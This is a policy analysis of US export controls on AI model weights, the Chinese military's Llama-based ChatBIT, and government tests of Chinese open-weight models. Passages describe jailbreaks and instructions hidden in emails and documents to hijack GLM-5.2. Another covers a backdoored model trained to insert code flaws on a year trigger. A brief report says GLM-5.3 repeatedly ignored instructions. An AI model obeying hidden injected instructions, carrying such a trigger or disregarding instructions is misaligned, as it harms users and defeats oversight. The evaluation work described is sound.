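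Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta also argued that an outdated model mattered little given how much China was spending on its own AI. Meta had an interest in minimizing the project's importance, but it was probably right about ChatBIT. Its argument is a weaker defence of publishing newer models, because the same researchers could fine-tune a much better one with almost as little effort.

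### The download and the licence

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Downloading them creates no export filing for BIS to search. The hosting website may log an account name and a network address, but a user can disguise both, and the ChatBIT researchers could have copied the file from a colleague in Beijing. Four hours of work on one server would not noticeably raise a university's electricity bill either. An American intelligence agency might have learned about the project by spying on the institutes, but officials would not have found it through the ordinary export control system.

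No one could have stopped the project after the download either, because Meta can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's machine. An API provider that discovers a military user can at least refuse further requests.

Meta's terms forbid using Llama for military purposes, espionage or weapons development. Meta could sue a user who breaks them, but it would have little chance of enforcing a claim against a Chinese military academy. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore, also notes that they are hard to enforce once others can modify a model.

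Meta's licence terms work better on people who expect to deal with Meta again or have something to lose in an American court. When Stanford researchers built a model on the first Llama, they held back the trained weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. The licence can also give Meta grounds to demand that a hosting site remove a copy, or to end a partnership with a company that breaks the terms.

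Meta's ban on military use also applied to Americans, and it probably restrained law-abiding US contractors more than the Chinese army. Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta opened Llama to US military contractors. Fortune (2024) remarked that Chinese researchers had been doing something similar without permission.

### Why export law leaves published weights alone

The EAR do not apply to most information that is public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The rule's examples include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit.

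When BIS briefly controlled model weights, it classed them as technology. If a developer posts weights on a public website, they become published technology and the EAR no longer cover them. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, follows this reasoning. Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, can therefore still download Llama freely.

The definition of "published" concerns dissemination, and Llama's terms mainly limit what people do with the model while allowing them to pass it on, though one could argue that the terms are themselves a restriction. BIS has treated open-weight models in general as published. The first Llama is harder to classify because Meta never offered it to the whole public and the definition leaves unclear whether a leak counts.

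The exclusion is a regulation, and BIS has made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. BIS could try to add model weights to these exceptions but has not done so.

### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to controlling models in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count included fine-tuning but not data collection. Sending such weights anywhere in the world would require a licence, with an exception for many recipients in the United States and 18 allied countries who met security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would refuse a licence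 by default.

The rule also covered foreign models if their developers had trained them on controlled chips. It left API access alone.

The threshold was high. Training the original 13-billion-parameter Llama took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1,300 times fewer than the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was about 30 times below it, and even Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, fell short at about 3.8 × 10^25. BIS chose training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability and said it would consider better measures. It might need to, because an efficient developer can produce a strong model with relatively little computation, as DeepSeek did with V3.

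Open weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. As examples of who benefited, it cited independent safety researchers and small companies that had built translation tools on open models. People could also fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the control if they used no more than about 2 × 10^25 further operations (or a quarter of the computation behind a leading open model, if that was higher). By the estimate above, ChatBIT used less than a millionth of that.

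The rule exempted the weights of any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, which could come from any country, on the grounds that nobody would have reason to steal them. If BIS had been enforcing the rule in June 2026, when the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the open-weight rankings, that model could have raised the capability level below which American companies were free to export closed weights.

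BIS never enforced the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) dates the press release announcing non-enforcement to 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline for companies to comply. As Kirkland & Ellis (2025) pointed out, the rule stayed formally in effect, so a company that sent powerful closed weights abroad without a licence would still have been breaking it. Pillsbury described companies as having to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

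In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Officials had earlier said the rule would repeal parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a "more streamlined framework". The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted overseas computing rentals. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that rule removed.

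The table shows what BIS would have required if it had enforced the rule, and what it requires now.

| Weights and recipient | Licence under the 2025 rule? | Licence since the repeal? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights, anyone | No | No |
| Closed weights above the threshold, Japanese company in Japan | No, if it met security conditions | Generally no |
| Closed weights above the threshold, Brazilian company | Yes, probably refused | Generally no |
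| Closed weights above the threshold, ordinary company in Shanghai | Yes, probably refused | Generally no |
| Closed weights, Zhipu | Yes, probably refused | Yes, probably refused |

American developers have strong commercial reasons not to hand their best weights to a company in Shanghai. The gap shown in the third and fourth rows matters more if a developer stores weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre or sells a copy to a customer that later passes it on. Unpublished weights are still subject to the general rules on listed parties, embargoed countries and certain military uses. The government can also act against a particular closed model, as it did when it briefly put export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but this depends on the developer still holding the only copies.

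### Whether to restrict open release

Those who want restrictions argue that if an American company publishes a powerful model, the Chinese army gets it without needing the controlled chips to train it. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption for open weights undermines the rest of the export control system. Under the 2025 rule, a developer that could not send its weights to a company in Brazil could still have published them for anyone to download.

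This argument holds only if the published model is better than what China already has. That was plausible in 2023, when Chinese military researchers chose to build on Llama. It is much less plausible now that Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. The Chinese army seems to have turned to them too, judging by reported mentions of DeepSeek in its procurement records. Withholding a model no better than DeepSeek's would hinder China very little, though withholding one far ahead of every open model could still matter.

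Both sides can agree that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. BIS wrote in 2025 that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could gain "permanent access" to its abilities. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can train those refusals away. Developers therefore have good reason to test a model before releasing it. But permanence does not make every release a mistake, since a model that adds nothing to what people can already download does little further harm.

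Free-speech law limits what the government could do. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court decided. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

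Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection, since nobody can read 13 billion numbers and learn what the developer thinks. Cremean (2026) argues in a law review article that courts generally defer to the government on export controls. Even so, a ban on posting a model would be harder to defend than a licence requirement for sending it to a particular buyer, because the ban would also keep it from Americans.

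Opponents of restrictions add that the United States gains when others build on its models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the world would settle on an open standard, much as phone makers settled on Android, and that the standard would be Chinese if America held back. Meta would profit from such a standard, but the argument has some merit, since a bank in Jakarta that cannot get an American model can download Zhipu's. Still, an open standard would give Washington less control than Clegg's comparison implies, because it cannot take back a published model the way it can block further chip sales to a company that misuses them.

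Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the government control exports of AI models. Congress did not pass it. The case for such a power is strongest when a model is well ahead of its open rivals and has a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon. A general ban on open release would cover many models for which China has ready substitutes.

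### Monitoring instead of restricting

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, considered three policies on open model weights for President Biden in July 2024: restricting them, monitoring them while preparing to respond, or accepting and promoting them. In its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA chose monitoring but wanted to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

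Monitoring meant collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on the results. FedScoop reports that collection could include research and, where appropriate, compulsory audits and disclosures. Officials would then develop benchmarks and definitions of when to intervene, and could eventually restrict access to models. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* focused on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and other tools.

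The proposal can work only if officials evaluate a model before its developer publishes it, or use what they learn from one release to judge the next. NTIA acknowledged that it had little insight into future releases. Evidence can also be slow to emerge. By the time Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a derivative of the first generation of Llama, Meta had released two more generations.

BIS promised in the Diffusion Rule to keep monitoring the risks of open weights, as NTIA had recommended. The rule also required the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy to decide which open model was the most capable. This would have given them a practical reason to monitor those risks too, but the requirement ended with the rule.

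In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report. His AI Action Plan that July still followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, and encouraged American companies to publish open models. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested some models, including Chinese open-weight ones. But there is no public evidence of the standing programme NTIA recommended for monitoring open-weight models, with agreed warning signs that would lead to restrictions.

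### What remains visible after release

Research papers are the easiest evidence of military use to obtain. They can identify the base model, the data and the institutions involved, as the ChatBIT paper did. But they over-represent academics who want credit, and an army can tell its researchers to stop publishing or to leave out the name of an American model.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied the Chinese army's plans for AI in command, surveillance and targeting by examining thousands of public procurement notices it issued in 2023 and 2024. A notice does not show that a supplier delivered a working system, but if it names a model or gives a hardware specification, analysts can use that to decide what to investigate next.

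Analysts can trace published derivative models. Many developers state which model they started from, and analysts can check this by comparing the two models' weights, because light fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. A military laboratory has little reason to publish its version, so this method is better for tracking commercial use.

A Llama derivative is easier to monitor when a company offers it as an online service. Analysts can open an account, question the model and look for similarities between its responses and those of the original. If the service runs on an American cloud, investigators can subpoena the provider for the customer's records. They would need an informant or an intercepted message to learn of a model running on a closed network inside a Chinese army base.

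## Chinese open-weight models used in the United States

An American company that downloads Zhipu's GLM-5.2 exports nothing, so officials have nothing to license under the export rules. They have to assess instead whether the model could harm its users or help someone attack other Americans, which depends heavily on whose computer runs it.

### Where the requests go

DeepSeek's phone app sends every question a user asks to DeepSeek, along with account and device details. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores this data in China, where the authorities can demand it. A company that connects its own software to DeepSeek's API shares less information about its employees' phones, but its requests still go to DeepSeek's servers.

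Downloaded weights are different because a file of numbers cannot open a network connection. If a hospital in Ohio runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, the patient records it gives the model stay on those servers unless other software sends them out. Some model packages include code that runs when a user loads them and could send data out, and an AI agent with access to email and the web could be tricked into forwarding a file. The hospital's engineers can prevent most such leaks by refusing to run the extra code and blocking outgoing connections.

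Other risks remain even on a sealed server. The developer could have trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, such as when it writes code for a particular company. The model's safeguards against misuse may be weak, and its answers may follow Beijing's line on politics. American companies could also come to depend on Chinese developers, a concern the think-tank report *Red Lines* (2026) raises alongside ideology and security flaws. But Beijing could cut off only new releases, so this dependence is milder than dependence on Chinese rare earths.

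Weak safeguards mostly endanger people other than the user, and they can be useful. Hugging Face, the American site where most developers publish open weights, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that runs a model itself also has to police its use, as a provider otherwise would. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging and monitoring among the company's responsibilities.

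### What government testers have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the government but cannot order anyone to stop using one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In late 2026, NIST renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI's newest assessment of a Chinese model, from 17 September 2026, covers Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the "most cyber-capable open-weight" model. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, and ran their own tests. In those tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models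 with their safeguards on.

The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack simulations at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

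In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They had it attempt a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attack.

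One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce it. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations rather than to a well-defended bank.

CAISI's fullest recent report is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, as an American business might. It tested the American models through their providers' APIs, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

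| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

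The Chinese models come close to US models on science questions but fall well behind on long programming and hacking tasks. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months old.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. But it never refused to build attacks in the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

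CAISI then tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was reading for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Some attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model did work, though GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed models.

### How far behind

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

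probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model an ability score. CAISI scales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The nearest match was GPT-5, from August 2025.

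DeepSeek's own benchmark results made V4 Pro look level with American models about two months old. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, however, the company's technical paper put the gap at three to six months. UK AISI separately estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. These estimates are close enough that the choice of tests could explain most of the difference.

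V4 Pro also cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that CAISI considered comparable in ability and price.

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, was much harsher. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, it compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks and found DeepSeek behind on performance, cost and security. NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

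A model's political bias can depend on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that autumn, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tests a model only in English could miss censorship that its Chinese-speaking customers would notice.

### Objections to the tests

CAISI belongs to a department that wants American companies to win, and its mandate includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its results still seem more credible than propaganda, because CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with unusual resistance to hijacking, reversed its earlier view of DeepSeek's costs, and committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results.

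Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. CAICT, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It put only four in its two lowest risk categories and nine in the medium-risk category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Critics have a stronger case against the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It fell far behind on abstract reasoning, PortBench and hacking puzzles, so giving those tests less weight would shorten the eight-month gap. PortBench is also secret, which stops developers from training on its questions but means outsiders can't check the result. Scores can also vary between runs. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3.

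In its safeguard comparison, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as bare weights and the American models with their providers' extra filters. The test is realistic for a business that downloads GLM-5.2, because no filters come with the weights. Zhipu may run filters of its own, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of the company's API might give different results. The test may understate the risk from the downloaded version, since CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

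### What a test cannot rule out

NIST has told the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in foreign systems. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered ability, hijacking and refusals, and those tests were unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the flaws, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior.

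Suppose a hidden behaviour appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A tester who sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

If about one request in a million set off a hidden trigger in an open-weight model, a large American company sending it a million requests a day would see the resulting behavior about once a day, and might take it for an ordinary mistake. Having the weights lets researchers examine the model's internal workings, whereas with a closed model they can examine only its replies. But no method yet reliably finds an unknown trigger.

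A model's strange behaviour is also poor evidence of its developer's intent. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with severe flaws 19% of the time when the prompt had no trigger words, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the system was for use in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, not deliberate sabotage. A company that uses the flawed code faces the same risk in either case, so it would do better to check all AI-written code than to guess at the developer's motives.

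### Bans on government use

Governments can most easily restrict what runs on their own devices. In early 2025 the Navy, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from state devices. These bans work well against employees typing confidential material into the app, but do much less about a contractor whose customer service software runs on DeepSeek's weights in a US data centre.

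The defence act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent fund, High-Flyer, from its systems, and restricts contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. These rules apply wherever the model runs. Contractors still have to decide whether the ban covers a model that an American start-up has fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights, and they may not know that a supplier's model was built this way.

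A less blunt approach is to test models before buying them. The General Services Administration buys for much of the government, and NIST says CAISI has agreed to help it evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that federal agencies share.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies covers firms rather than products. The Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 it will also be barred from buying many of their products through third parties. Tencent, which publishes open-weight models, is on the list. Private companies may still use its models, though some will avoid them to protect their reputation or their chances of winning Pentagon work.

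### The Kaspersky precedent

Commerce has a much broader power over the private market. Under a 2019 executive order, it can prohibit transactions in information technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls or has jurisdiction over, if the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security. The BIS office that has been focusing on cars uses this power.

The Commerce Department issued its first ban on a particular company's products in June 2024, against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Federal agencies had been removing Kaspersky's products since 2017, but businesses and households could still buy them. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could compel the company to cooperate, that antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and that Kaspersky could install malicious code through updates or withhold protection. Commerce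 did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of this. Kaspersky objected that the concerns were theoretical.

Under the ban, Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July 2024 and stop sending updates to American customers on 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software. The order did not need to punish them, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

Much of this reasoning applies to DeepSeek's app and API, because DeepSeek is under Chinese jurisdiction, receives users' data and can change its service at any time. The precedent fits downloaded weights poorly. DeepSeek cannot see how people use their copies or alter them after download, and cutting off updates would not disable them. Commerce would have to rely on the possibility of a hidden defect, which testers cannot yet confirm or rule out.

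A ban on weights would mainly restrict American intermediaries. The Commerce Department could forbid Hugging Face to host a model and cloud companies to offer it. This would stop most casual use, but copies would remain on private servers and foreign websites. The companies could sue. The emergency-powers statute behind the 2019 order exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly on that ground. It is unclear whether model weights qualify.

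| Tool | Where it applies | Use against Chinese AI by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device bans | Equipment of the agency or state concerned | Several, mainly against DeepSeek's app |
| Defence procurement law | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for it | DeepSeek and High-Flyer, by name |
| Chinese military companies list | Pentagon purchases | Covers some developers, including Tencent |
| Commerce's technology supply-chain power | The whole American market | No public ban on a model |

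*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described the same pattern in October, in which procurement bans and technical defences against distillation replace a general ban. Axios had reported in August that the administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. A national ban would now disrupt many more American businesses than it would have when R1 appeared.

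### Who is using them

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, reports more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Both figures are worldwide, and downloads are a crude measure of use, since an automated system may download the same file a thousand times, while a bank may download a model once for all its employees.

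Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2025 that 20% to 30% of the start-ups seeking money from his firm used open models, and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones. That is 16% to 24% of the start-ups, though the estimate is one investor's impression. Larger companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen.

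An American product's use of a Chinese model can easily go unnoticed. When Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes programming tools, launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user soon spotted the Chinese model's name in an identifier, and Cursor confirmed that it had used the model. The company said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model, and the rest into its own training. Cursor ran Composer 2 through Fireworks AI, an American host, so programmers using it were not sending their code to Beijing.

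No agency keeps a register that would have included Composer 2. Downloads do not go through customs and often come from American servers. Companies generally do not have to tell the government which models their products contain, and the usual open licences do not require them to tell the model's developer either. Cloud hosts have some information about how their own customers use models, but none about models that companies run on their own machines.

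NIST includes the adoption of foreign AI systems among the subjects CAISI should assess, but CAISI has no power to demand this information from businesses. It has used public download counts instead. A month after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, CAISI found that users had downloaded it less than 5% as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss over the same period after release. That suggested little interest in the model, but the counts did not show which companies were using it.

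The government could start by requiring its own suppliers to list the models in their products, including the base model of anything they have fine-tuned. For Kimi K2.5, the nearest existing requirement is in Moonshot's licence, under which products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.
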